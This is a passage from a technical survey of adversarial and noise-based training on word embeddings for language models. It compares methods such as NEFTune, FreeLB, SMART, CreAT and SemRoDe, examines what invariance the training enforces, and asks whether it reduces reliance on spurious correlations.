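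Dropout could also explain the gain. R3F fine-tunes with 10% dropout, so unless the clean and noisy passes use the same dropout mask, their predictions will differ even without added noise. The penalty would then mostly train the model to give the same answer under different masks. Running the penalty with $\sigma=0$ would test this, but the paper reports no such run.

Other work also suggests that the form of the penalty matters. *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats virtual adversarial training as one of a family of penalties on the difference between predictions for clean and noisy inputs. The paper reports that with a suitable measure of that difference, BERT-base can generalise about as well as the larger BERT-large.

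### NEFTune: noise without a penalty

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) dropped the penalty as well and added noise during instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a language model on instructions paired with good responses. For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers per embedding, each training step draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each of the $Ld$ embedding numbers, multiplies it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, and adds the result to that embedding number. The step then computes the ordinary loss once, so the method adds almost no computation. The noise has a total length of about $\alpha/\sqrt3$, or 2.9 for $\alpha=5$.

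AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-2-7B won 29.8% of these comparisons when fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset without noise, and 64.7% when fine-tuned with it. On three other datasets, noise raised the win rate by 7.5 to 9.3 percentage points.

The NEFTune paper also compares NEFTune directly with FreeLB on LLaMA-1-7B, with ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate was 62.30% with plain fine-tuning, 63.48% with FreeLB after tuning its settings, and 67.45% with NEFTune. Tom Goldstein co-authored both methods, so FreeLB was probably tuned competently. But each figure comes from a single training run and has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts, so NEFTune's four-point lead over FreeLB is suggestive but not conclusive.

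Part of the gain comes from longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. On Alpaca, noise increased the average response from 375 to 1,062 characters. Jain and colleagues tested this explanation on LLaMA-1, where plain fine-tuning won 32.4% of comparisons and NEFTune won 62.0%. Asking the plain model for a "long and comprehensive" response raised its win rate to 48.0%, about half of NEFTune's gain, though these responses were still only 621 characters long. Preventing the model from stopping early made its responses as long as NEFTune's but raised the win rate only to 38.6%. That result doesn't rule out length as the main cause, because forcing a model to continue after it would have stopped may produce poor text.

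People also preferred the responses from the model trained with noise, by 88 to 30 with 22 draws, but the judges were the paper's own authors. Jain and colleagues chose the noise level from three candidates by AlpacaEval score, which somewhat inflates the reported gains. Scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

Jain and colleagues suggest that noise reduces overfitting to the wording, format and length of the training responses, though they say they have no conclusive understanding of why the method works. The model trained with noise fitted the Alpaca data less closely and had a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. The noise was small enough that every token embedding in their sample of training texts stayed closer to its original value than to any other token's embedding.

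NEFTune shows that noise can change how a chat model writes, without a search for the worst-case direction or a penalty. But NEFTune had little effect on tasks with a correct answer, where FreeLB and SMART improved accuracy.

### CreAT: attacking the representation

*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that whether the worst-case direction helps depends on what it disturbs. The paper divides a model such as BERT into an encoder, which turns the embeddings into a representation of each token in its context, and a small classifier, which predicts the answer from that representation.

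Wu and colleagues measured how strongly perturbations affected the encoder and the classifier early in training. On all four tasks, adversarial perturbations raised the loss more than random noise did. On SST-2 and MNLI, they also changed the encoder's output much more than noise did, and adversarial training improved accuracy by 1.2 points on SST-2 and 0.9 on MNLI. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, they changed the encoder's output no more than noise did, and accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Wu and colleagues infer that the perturbations on HellaSwag mainly fooled the classifier and left the encoder no more robust.

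Their method, CreAT, therefore looks for a perturbation that affects both parts:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)-\tau\,S\big(h_\theta(X),\,h_\theta(X+\delta)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the encoder's output, $S$ is the cosine similarity between its clean and perturbed versions, and $\tau$ sets how much the attack concentrates on the encoder. With $\tau=0$, the method is ordinary adversarial training. Once the attack has found $\delta^*$, the model trains on the average of the clean loss and the loss under $\delta^*$.

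The table shows results for BERT-base, averaged over five runs. DREAM has questions about dialogues, AlphaNLI has questions about which explanation best fits two observations, and RACE has questions from English reading exams.

| Training | MNLI | DREAM | HellaSwag | AlphaNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.3 | 63.0 | 39.4 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| FreeLB | 85.5 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
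| SMART | 85.6 | 64.5 | 39.2 | 65.1 | 63.3 |
| Adversarial training ($\tau=0$) | 85.2 | 63.8 | 36.0 | 64.9 | 63.0 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 66.0 | 40.5 | 67.0 | 68.0 |

All the methods improved MNLI scores by about a point. On RACE, the three older methods lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 2.5 points, while CreAT raised it by 2.7. The paper reports an average gain of 0.1 points for FreeLB across the last four tasks and a fifth, finding names in text, but its own scores give an average loss of 0.3.

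Wu and colleagues also used CreAT for pretraining. On AdvGLUE, a version of GLUE with examples altered to mislead models, BERT-base averaged 35.4% without further pretraining, 36.4% after another 100,000 ordinary steps, and 39.1% after the same number of steps with CreAT. Further pretraining with CreAT also raised the stronger DeBERTa-large's score from 59.1% to 61.1%.

Their ablation compares noise with the worst-case direction under one training objective, over three runs:

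| Perturbation | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random noise | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Raises the loss | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Changes the encoder's output | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Does both (CreAT) | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

Adversarial training clearly beat noise only on MNLI, by 1.1 points, although Wu and colleagues write that it did so on all three tasks. The AlphaNLI scores are equal, and the 0.4-point difference on DREAM is within the usual variation between runs.

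In the ablation, perturbations aimed only at the encoder helped on DREAM and AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI below that of plain fine-tuning. This also complicates Wu and colleagues' own theory, because disturbing the representation can't be the whole reason adversarial training works. They leave explaining the result to future work.

### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair test would use the same loss function, computing time and tuning for noise and the worst-case direction, but none of these comparisons matches all three.

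| Comparison | Same loss function? | Same compute? | Same tuning? | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues, IMDB with KL penalty | Yes | No | Unclear | Worst case |
| Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, MNIST images | Yes | No | Yes | Worst case |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues, R3F and SMART | Nearly | No | Similar search budgets | About equal |
| Jain and colleagues, NEFTune and FreeLB | No | No | Unclear | Noise |
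| Wu and colleagues, ablation | Yes | No | Only in part | Worst case on MNLI, otherwise about equal |

Wu and colleagues gave every perturbation in their ablation the same radius, 0.1. This puts noise at a disadvantage, because noise of a given length is much weaker than an adversarial perturbation of that length. Noise might have done better at a radius chosen for it, and NEFTune's noise was far longer, though on a different model. Noise also needs fewer passes through the network, and none of the studies used the time saved to train the noisy model for longer or to average over several random draws.

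With the same loss function, the worst-case direction gives about one point more accuracy than random noise on IMDB and MNLI, so searching for it does help on sentiment classification and inference. But a consistency penalty with random noise captured about two-fifths of the gain on IMDB and roughly matched SMART on GLUE. An improvement from SMART or virtual adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything specific from worst cases.

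## What invariance does the training enforce?

Invariance means that a model's output stays the same under a given set of changes to its input. Ideally, a language model would give the same answer to any two texts with the same meaning. Adversarial training on embeddings instead trains the model to give the same answer everywhere in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original embeddings. What the model learns to ignore depends on which other texts, if any, have embeddings inside that ball.

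### The training flattens the loss

Close to a text, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$, the same sum of shifts times gradients as in the one-step method. The largest possible rise is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(X+\delta)-L(X)\;\approx\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}g\cdot\delta\;=\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|_*$$

where $\|g\|_*$ is the dual norm of the gradient, defined as the largest value that $g\cdot\delta$ can take when $\delta$ has size 1.

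If the perturbation's size is its Euclidean length, the dual norm is also Euclidean length, and the result is the $\varepsilon\|g\|$ of the one-step method. If the limit applies to each number separately, as in SMART, the worst perturbation moves every number by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. With the gradient from the earlier two-word example (0.3, −0.4, 0 and 1.2) and a radius of 0.13, the loss rises by 0.169 under the Euclidean limit, as before, and by 0.13 × 1.9 = 0.247 under the separate limits.

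Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, work out what this means for training. A model that trains on the average of the clean and perturbed losses approximately minimises

$$L(X)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_*$$

The second term is small where the loss hardly changes with the embeddings, so the training flattens the loss around each training text. With Euclidean length, this is the method Drucker and LeCun published in 1991 as "double backpropagation". They hoped it would improve results on new data, and Miyato and colleagues perturbed embeddings for the same reason.

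The derivation is exact only for tiny perturbations. At a larger radius, the curvature of the loss could matter more than its slope, although the slope dominated in the image experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. For linear classifiers, *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds that hold at any radius, and concludes that adversarial training essentially penalises the dual norm of the weights. A large weight incurs the same penalty whether its feature carries the meaning or is only spuriously correlated with the label.

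Virtual adversarial training flattens the prediction instead of the loss. With two labels, the largest divergence within the radius is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\,\|\nabla p\|^2}{2\,p(1-p)}$$

where $\nabla p$ is the gradient of the predicted probability $p$ with respect to the embeddings.

A model can have a flat loss simply because it is very confident, even if it doesn't ignore the perturbation. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length $(1-p)\|w\|$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct label and $w$ is the weight vector. Training can halve this length by halving the weights with $p$ fixed, or by raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 with $w$ fixed.

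The training also flattens the loss only around the texts it uses. In image experiments, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a "striking discrepancy" between the gradients on training and test images, which suggests that flatness carries over poorly to new data. Miyato and colleagues found a similar problem on IMDB, where models adversarially trained on labelled reviews eventually overfitted even in their resistance to perturbations. Virtual adversarial training, which also used unlabelled reviews, kept adversarial losses on the test set low.

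### Smoothness is not invariance of meaning

Jiang and colleagues describe SMART's penalty as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the output near a training text can change only in proportion to the size of the perturbation. This smoothness does not constrain how the model treats a paraphrase that lies further away.

A perturbation must have the same shape as the table of embeddings, so it can't produce the many paraphrases that differ in length from the original. For example, no perturbation of any size turns "The judge was paid by the actor", which has seven words, into "The actor paid the judge", which has five. The training therefore can't directly teach a model that the two sentences mean the same thing.

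Word embedding perturbations are also poorly suited to representing changes in word order. A transformer represents each token's position with a separate embedding, which Zhu and colleagues do not perturb. A perturbation would have to replace both nouns to turn "The actor paid the judge" into "The judge paid the actor", which has a different meaning.

### What does the ball contain?

The settings that Miyato and colleagues used on IMDB make it possible to estimate whether the ball around a review contains any other review. Each normalised embedding has 256 numbers with a variance of 1, so its typical length is about $\sqrt{256}=16$. At a radius of 5, a perturbation spread evenly over the 239 words of an average review moves each word by

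$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{239}}\approx0.32$$

which is 2% of its length.

To compare this with the distance between words, suppose two embeddings each have length 16 and their cosine distance is $c$. Their Euclidean distance is then $16\sqrt{2c}$.

| Words | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| "good" and "bad", baseline | 0.361 | 13.6 |
| "good" and "bad", after adversarial training | 0.463 | 15.4 |
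| "great" and its nearest neighbour, baseline | 0.244 | 11.2 |
| "great" and its nearest neighbour, after either kind of adversarial training | 0.159 | 9.0 |

Even if the whole perturbation went into a single word, it would move "good" only 37% of the way to "bad" in the baseline, and it wouldn't move "great" as far as its nearest neighbour. At these vector lengths, a radius of 5 reaches another word only if the cosine distance between the two words is below 0.05.

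The estimate assumes that the published cosine distances refer to the normalised embeddings and that the embeddings of the words in the table have about average length. Normalisation fixes only the average length over the text, so individual embeddings can differ. The second assumption can be quite wrong without changing the conclusion, because at the baseline angle between "good" and "bad", a perturbation of length 5 could move one embedding onto the other only if both were shorter than about 6.5.

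When a perturbation is spread evenly, the same radius can move each word further in a short text than in a long one. Sato and colleagues also used a radius of 5 on Rotten Tomatoes, where the average sentence has 20 words. An even spread moves each of those words by 1.12, or 7% of the length of a typical word vector, though a single word can still move by as much as 5.

On these numbers, the ball around a review contains the review itself and otherwise only tables that match no text, so training on it includes no examples of one real word replacing another. Any benefit for real substitutions must come indirectly, for example if the model's output changes little even well beyond the radius, or if the training rearranges the embeddings, as it did with "good" and "bad".

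### Is an attack on embeddings "strictly stronger"?

Zhu and colleagues claim that their attack on embeddings is "strictly stronger" than one on text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no text can. This is nearly right if the perturbation can be any size, since replacing a word also perturbs its embedding. The exception is a replacement that splits into a different number of tokens, because a perturbation can't change the number of embeddings.

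When the perturbation's size is limited, the claim holds only if the ball contains the substitution, and the IMDB estimate suggests that it often doesn't. The ball must be larger to contain an attack that replaces several words. For ten replacements, each 9 away from the original word, the radius must be at least $9\sqrt{10}\approx28$. FreeLB doesn't normalise the embeddings, so these distances don't apply to it directly, but *SemRoDe* points out that word substitutions often exceed FreeLB's radius too. Neither kind of attack is stronger in general, because each can produce inputs that the other can't.

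Enlarging the ball until it contains other words causes a different problem, because those words can change the sentence's meaning. *SemRoDe* gives an example in which FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB with a larger radius, perturbed a news item about Tiger Woods using about 30 large gradient steps. When the researchers converted the perturbed embeddings back to tokens, "already lost out on the majors" had become "strong lost partners love the majors". They also found that training with so many steps made the method less effective. TextFooler, which picks from lists of similar words, kept the sentence more readable but replaced "majors", meaning golf tournaments, with "commandant".

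### How flat are the trained models?

Zhu and colleagues measured how flat RoBERTa-large's loss was around individual examples. They took development-set examples that all their models classified correctly, which left 227 from RTE, 850 from CoLA and 355 from MRPC. They ran 2,000 steps of PGD around each one to find the largest increase in the loss. They chose the radius separately for each example, starting slightly above the training radius and shrinking it until PGD found no point in the ball that the FreeLB model misclassified.

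The table shows the median largest increase in units of 0.0001, with the median loss on the clean text in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 5.1 (4.5) | 4.7 (6.2) | 3.0 (4.1) |
| CoLA | 6.1 (5.2) | 128.2 (436.1) | 1.4 (7.2) |
| MRPC | 102 (19) | 57 (54) | 36 (27) |

FreeLB has the smallest increase on all three datasets. Choosing the radii to suit FreeLB gives it an advantage, but it also had the smallest increases when Zhu and colleagues chose the radii to suit the PGD model.

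The differences are very small in practice. On a typical RTE example, the worst perturbation lowers the probability of the correct answer from about 99.96% to 99.90% after ordinary training and to 99.93% after FreeLB. Even with ordinary training, perturbations barely changed the model's predictions on most of the examples it got right.

Differences in confidence also distort the comparison. On CoLA, the PGD model's loss increases 21 times as much as the ordinary model's, but its clean loss is 84 times higher, so it was much less confident to begin with. Dividing each increase by the clean loss roughly corrects for this. On CoLA, the ratio is 1.2 for ordinary training, 0.3 for PGD and 0.2 for FreeLB, so both adversarial methods made the model flatter. On MRPC, the ratios are 5.4, 1.1 and 1.3, so PGD does slightly better than FreeLB.

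The medians also don't show that a few examples are fragile. For the ordinary model on RTE, the standard deviation of the increase in loss is about 1.5, roughly 3,000 times the median. For the spread to be that wide, the loss must have risen by about 3 on at least one example, which leaves the correct answer with a probability of 5% or less. FreeLB's standard deviation on RTE is 0.16 with the radii chosen for FreeLB but 1.11 with those chosen for PGD, so its models have fragile examples too.

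Zhu and colleagues say that greater invariance accompanies better results on new data, but their scores only partly support this. On RTE, the three models rank in the same order on both measures. On MRPC, the ordinary model had by far the largest loss increase, yet it also had the highest accuracy, at 91.67% compared with 91.17% for both adversarial methods.

### Distance and meaning don't match

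Embeddings don't guarantee that texts with the same meaning are closer together than texts with different meanings, so training on a ball may not enforce invariance of meaning. In the baseline of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was closer to "good" than "excellent" was. If the three embeddings have similar lengths, any ball around "good" that is large enough to include "excellent" also includes "bad", and training on it would teach the model to treat praise and criticism alike.

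Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, use the term "distance-oracle misalignment" for this problem, following earlier work on images. The oracle $O$ is the true labelling. Distance and oracle are misaligned around a text $x$ if some $\tilde x_f$ with the same true label lies further away than some $\tilde x_o$ with a different one:

$$O(\tilde x_f)=O(x)\neq O(\tilde x_o),\qquad \mathrm{dist}(x,\tilde x_f)>\mathrm{dist}(x,\tilde x_o)$$

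In that case, no radius is right. Any ball small enough to exclude $\tilde x_o$, where the model should change its answer, also excludes $\tilde x_f$, where the model should keep its answer. The problem also exists for images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that finding a norm that faithfully reflects human perception would be a project in its own right.

### Fickle and obstinate examples

Chen and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes a model can make on an edited input. They call an example "fickle" if the model changes its answer even though the true label stays the same, and "obstinate" if the model keeps its answer even though the true label changes. Adversarial training targets only fickle examples, so it could make models more obstinate.

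Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and QQP with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with others from a synonym list during training. They then ran two attacks on the models. The synonym attack could replace any number of words. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite, and they used it only on examples where this was likely to change the label, such as pairs of duplicate questions.

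They also tested A2T and their own remedy, balanced adversarial training. The remedy adds a penalty on the model's internal representations:

$$\max\big(0,\;d(x,\tilde x_f)+m-d(x,\tilde x_o)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two representations, $\tilde x_f$ is the text with synonyms swapped in, $\tilde x_o$ is the text with an antonym, and the margin $m$ is 1. If the synonym version lies 0.2 away and the antonym version 0.5 away, the penalty is 0.7. Training lowers the penalty by pulling the synonym version closer and pushing the antonym version away.

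Each cell in the table gives the success rate of the synonym attack followed by that of the antonym attack, in percent.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | A2T | SAFER | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6 / 57.5 | 21.7 / 56.5 | 10.6 / 63.3 | 25.7 / 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9 / 55.9 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 27.5 / 33.0 |
| BERT, QQP | 21.2 / 44.9 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 15.7 / 16.2 |
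| RoBERTa, QQP | 18.9 / 40.5 | 13.0 / 42.4 | 4.9 / 46.1 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

SAFER greatly lowered the synonym attack's success rate but raised the antonym attack's by 5 to 11 points. With A2T, the antonym attack's success rate rose by 1 to 2 points for RoBERTa and fell for BERT, by 1 point on MNLI and 9 on QQP. These figures don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that A2T also makes models more obstinate. Balanced training lowered both attacks' success rates in every case, though it protected less well against synonyms than SAFER did.

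The effect also depends on the kind of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, they found that SAFER again made models more obstinate on QQP but caused no significant trade-off on MNLI.

Some of the antonym attack's successes aren't real mistakes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still entails "we should have some outdoor activities" after "great" becomes "bad". SAFER's synonym lists may also be flawed, because they came from nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words occur together, and such neighbours can include opposites. If the lists do include opposites, SAFER would have trained the models directly to ignore some antonyms.

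The study tested training on real words rather than perturbed embeddings, so it shows the danger of allowing too wide a set of changes. The small balls used on IMDB probably carry less of this risk, because they don't reach "bad" from "good". They don't reach synonyms either, so they don't directly teach the model to accept them.

### Fitting the perturbation to the words

Several methods try to bring the perturbations closer to changes that real text could undergo. The version by Sato and colleagues combines the directions to each word's ten nearest neighbours. Each direction has length 1, and the radius limits the combined size of their weights across the whole text. They set the radius to 15 instead of 5. If their embeddings also have a typical length of 16, a single weight of 15 would move "good" past "bad". But if the weights are spread evenly over 239 words, each word gets just under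 1, so most words stay far from any neighbour.

The restriction helped more on some datasets than on IMDB. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it lowered the error rate from 5.94% to 5.58% on Elec, from 10.93% to 10.07% on RCV1 and from 15.84% to 14.24% on Rotten Tomatoes, but raised it from 0.92% to 0.99% on DBpedia. Sato and colleagues had expected the restriction to hurt performance. They suggest that the directions of real words contain useful information.

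Other tests on IMDB make that explanation less convincing. Moving towards randomly chosen neighbours gave an error rate of 6.69%, barely below the 6.74% for random noise. Moving towards the single most damaging neighbour, which most resembles a real substitution, gave 6.64%. Only the weighted mixture of all ten neighbours lowered the rate to 6.08%. The restriction also doesn't rule out shifts that reverse a word's meaning, such as from "better" to "worse".

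Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, give each token its own limit. They add two features to FreeLB:

1. A table stores one perturbation for every token in the vocabulary. When "good" appears in a new text, the search starts from the perturbation that "good" had last time instead of from random noise.
2. After each gradient step, the method multiplies every token's perturbation by its previous size divided by the largest in the text.

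Suppose two tokens have perturbations of length 0.5 and 0.1, and a gradient step adds 0.1 to each. The multipliers are 1 and 0.2, so the new lengths are 0.6 and 0.04. The larger perturbation grows while the smaller one shrinks, so the search concentrates on the tokens that affect the loss most. The method also adds a second perturbation, computed over the whole text as in FreeLB, and shrinks either one if it exceeds the radius.

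The method raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, compared with 79.4 for FreeLB. On the development sets, it scored 74.0% on RTE and 85.7% on MNLI, compared with FreeLB's 70.0% and 85.3%. But it limits how far each word's embedding can move according to the model's sensitivity to the word, not the word's meaning. In a film review, the loss probably depends most on words like "good", so the method lets their embeddings move furthest, even though changing these words is also most likely to change the correct label.

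*SemRoDe* uses an attack such as TextFooler, rather than perturbations within a ball, to alter a tenth of the training texts. It then penalizes the distance between the model's internal representations of the original texts and those of the altered ones. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two groups as wholes and shrinks as their distributions become more alike. A replacement word can therefore be far from the original in embedding space, as long as the later layers bring the two groups together.

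On MR, a dataset of short film reviews, BERT trained this way was 39.0% accurate under attack by TextFooler, compared with 13.8% after ordinary training and 16.4% after FreeLB++. Its clean accuracy was 85.8%, close to the ordinary model's 86.0%. Training on texts altered by PWWS, which uses WordNet, gave almost the same accuracy under TextFooler (38.2%), so the model had learned more than the word list of a single attack. Using plain Euclidean distance as the penalty lowered accuracy under attack to 8.0%, which is worse than ordinary training.

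Generating the altered texts for *SemRoDe* and training on them took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, while FreeLB++ took 12.7 times as long.

The penalty compares all the original texts with all the altered ones, regardless of their labels. It can therefore shrink without bringing an altered positive review any closer to the positive originals. *SemRoDe* acknowledges this limitation, and also expects no protection against perturbed embeddings that match no word, because the model never trains on any. If TextFooler changes the meaning of a review, the penalty still pulls the altered version's representation towards those of the originals.

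## Does it stop models from relying on spurious correlations?

Adversarial training might stop models from relying on spurious correlations if many spurious cues are brittle, meaning that a small shift in the embeddings can make them point to the wrong label. A model that relies on such a cue has a high adversarial loss, so training should push it towards better evidence. Similar reasoning is common in image recognition. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports that the few earlier works on both adversarial attacks and spurious correlations mostly attribute models' vulnerability to attack to spurious correlations.

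Adversarial training penalises cues that are easy to disturb, whether or not they relate to the meaning. When a spurious cue is large and stable and the genuine evidence is subtle, training can push the model towards the spurious cue.

### Two cues and a linear classifier

A simple example is a classifier with two inputs, a genuine cue and a spurious one. Each input is a number whose sign points to one of two labels. The classifier multiplies the genuine cue by a weight $w_g$ and the spurious cue by a weight $w_s$, adds the results, and uses the sign of the sum to choose the label. The adversary can change each input by up to 1 in either direction.

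Suppose the genuine cue has size 2 and is always right, while the spurious cue has size 0.5 and is right in 90% of cases. The margin is the sum, counted as positive if it points to the correct label. With positive weights, the adversary lowers it by $w_g+w_s$, so the worst-case margin is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{spurious cue right:}\quad & 2w_g+0.5w_s-(w_g+w_s)=w_g-0.5w_s\\ \text{spurious cue wrong:}\quad & 2w_g-0.5w_s-(w_g+w_s)=w_g-1.5w_s\end{aligned}$$

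Any weight on the spurious cue lowers both margins, so in this case adversarial training sets $w_s$ to 0, as intended. Ordinary training would give the cue some weight, because the cue predicts the correct label nine times out of ten.

Now swap the sizes. The genuine cue has size 0.5 and is still always right, and the spurious cue has size 2 and is still right in 90% of cases:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{spurious cue right:}\quad & 0.5w_g+2w_s-(w_g+w_s)=-0.5w_g+w_s\\ \text{spurious cue wrong:}\quad & 0.5w_g-2w_s-(w_g+w_s)=-0.5w_g-3w_s\end{aligned}$$

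This time any weight on the genuine cue lowers both margins, so adversarial training sets $w_g$ to 0. (A negative weight would do even worse.) With the usual logistic loss, it then chooses $w_s$ to minimise

$$0.9\log\big(1+e^{-w_s}\big)+0.1\log\big(1+e^{3w_s}\big)$$

which is lowest at $w_s\approx0.8$. The classifier follows the spurious cue everywhere and gets the other 10% of cases wrong, even when nobody attacks it.

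Ordinary training can reach 100% accuracy on the same data if it makes $w_g$ more than four times $w_s$. With weights of 5 and 1, for example, the margin is 4.5 when the spurious cue is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. Reaching such weights takes time, though. Starting from zero, the first gradient step raises $w_s$ 3.2 times as much as $w_g$, because the spurious cue's average contribution is $0.9\times2-0.1\times2=1.6$, compared with 0.5 for the genuine cue. An ordinary classifier whose training stops early would therefore also fail on the 10% of examples where the spurious cue is wrong.

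The failure depends on the radius. Below 0.5, the genuine cue keeps some of its value even in the worst case, and the adversarially trained classifier can still reach 100% accuracy. The radius separates large cues from small ones, which helps only if the small ones are spurious.

Many spurious cues in text are whole words, and changing one word into another takes a large perturbation. In the IMDB estimate above, even a perturbation concentrated on one word would move "good" only about a third of the way to "bad", so it probably couldn't turn "not" into a neutral word either. The negation cue would remain after the attack, just as a genuinely informative word like "terrible" would.

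### Why an attack can make spurious features useful

Moayeri and colleagues use linear regression to study the problem, so the model predicts a number instead of a label. The correct output depends only on a set of core features and noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no information about the output once the core features are known. All the features follow a joint normal distribution.

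For a linear model with weights $\theta$, the worst perturbation increases the size of the error on every example by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, where $\|\theta\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. Squaring the error and averaging gives the adversarial loss, which is Moayeri and colleagues' theorem in expanded form:

$$L(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$$

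Here $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the model's error on clean data. If $\varepsilon=0$, only the clean error remains, and the best model gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. With a larger $\varepsilon$, a model with a slightly larger clean error can be better if its dual norm is smaller.

Using spurious features can make the dual norm smaller. Suppose a model uses one core feature with weight 1, and a spurious feature is almost a copy of it. The model can make nearly the same predictions by giving each feature a weight of 1/2. The table shows the dual norm before and after this change for different limits on the attack.

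| Limit on the attack | Dual norm of the weights | Core feature only | Half from a spurious copy of equal size | Half from a spurious copy three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change ($\ell_1$) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Under the first two limits, the adversary has a single budget for all the features, so it must spread that budget more thinly when a model uses more features. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the adversary can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the weight over an equally large copy doesn't help. A larger copy still helps, because the same change disturbs it proportionally less. This is why the classifier with the large spurious cue fails.

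The theorem shows that the best weights can include spurious features, but not that they always do. Moayeri and colleagues found the pattern for each norm by solving the formula numerically with two core features and three spurious ones. They measured reliance as the share of the squared weights that falls on the spurious features. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, this share grew with the radius. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it did so only when they scaled up the spurious features.

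They then changed the correlations between the core and spurious features and compared two adversarially trained models, one restricted to the core features and one that could use all the features. On unchanged data, either model could have the lower loss. When the correlations changed, the model with access to all the features always degraded more.

### Image classifiers lean more on backgrounds

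Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on 20 classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet. The classifiers were ResNets, a common type of image model, in two sizes, trained with $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ limits and five radii for each. The spurious cue was mostly the photograph's background.

ImageNet-9 is a fairly direct test. It pastes objects onto backgrounds from either other photographs of the same class or random ones. The "background gap" is the difference in accuracy between the two. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models had a larger gap than the ordinary model of the same size, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models did, no more than expected by chance. The larger ResNet lost 9.7% of its accuracy on random backgrounds after ordinary training and 18.9% after $\ell_2$ training with a radius of 5.

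Waterbirds is an artificial dataset in which 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues froze the 20 models and trained a new final layer on this data. All ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones when the background didn't match the bird.

Unedited photographs gave similar results. ObjectNet shows household objects in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Because adversarially trained models had lower accuracy on ImageNet, Moayeri and colleagues compared the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was lower for adversarially trained models. On ImageNet-C, which blurs or distorts the whole picture but leaves the correlation with the background intact, the ratio was about the same for all models. This supports their explanation,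 though an unusual viewpoint also changes how the object looks.

Another test added noise to either the background or the object in an image. If background noise lowers accuracy a lot compared with object noise, the model depends on the background. Training with $\ell_2$ attacks made models relatively less sensitive to the object on both datasets, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, and the effect grew with the attack radius. Training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks did so only on RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that spurious features are smaller in Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000 classes instead of 10, but they didn't measure this.

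A spurious cue can even make a model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 photographs so that red mostly went with five of the classes and green with the other five. They trained models on the tinted images and attacked them on test images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint became more reliable, and the gain was up to four times as large as on clean images. So a model may resist attacks partly by relying on a cue that would fail on other data.

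### How much of this carries over to text?

The work on regression and images disproves the general claim that adversarial training stops models from relying on spurious correlations, but it doesn't show that embedding perturbations make language models worse.

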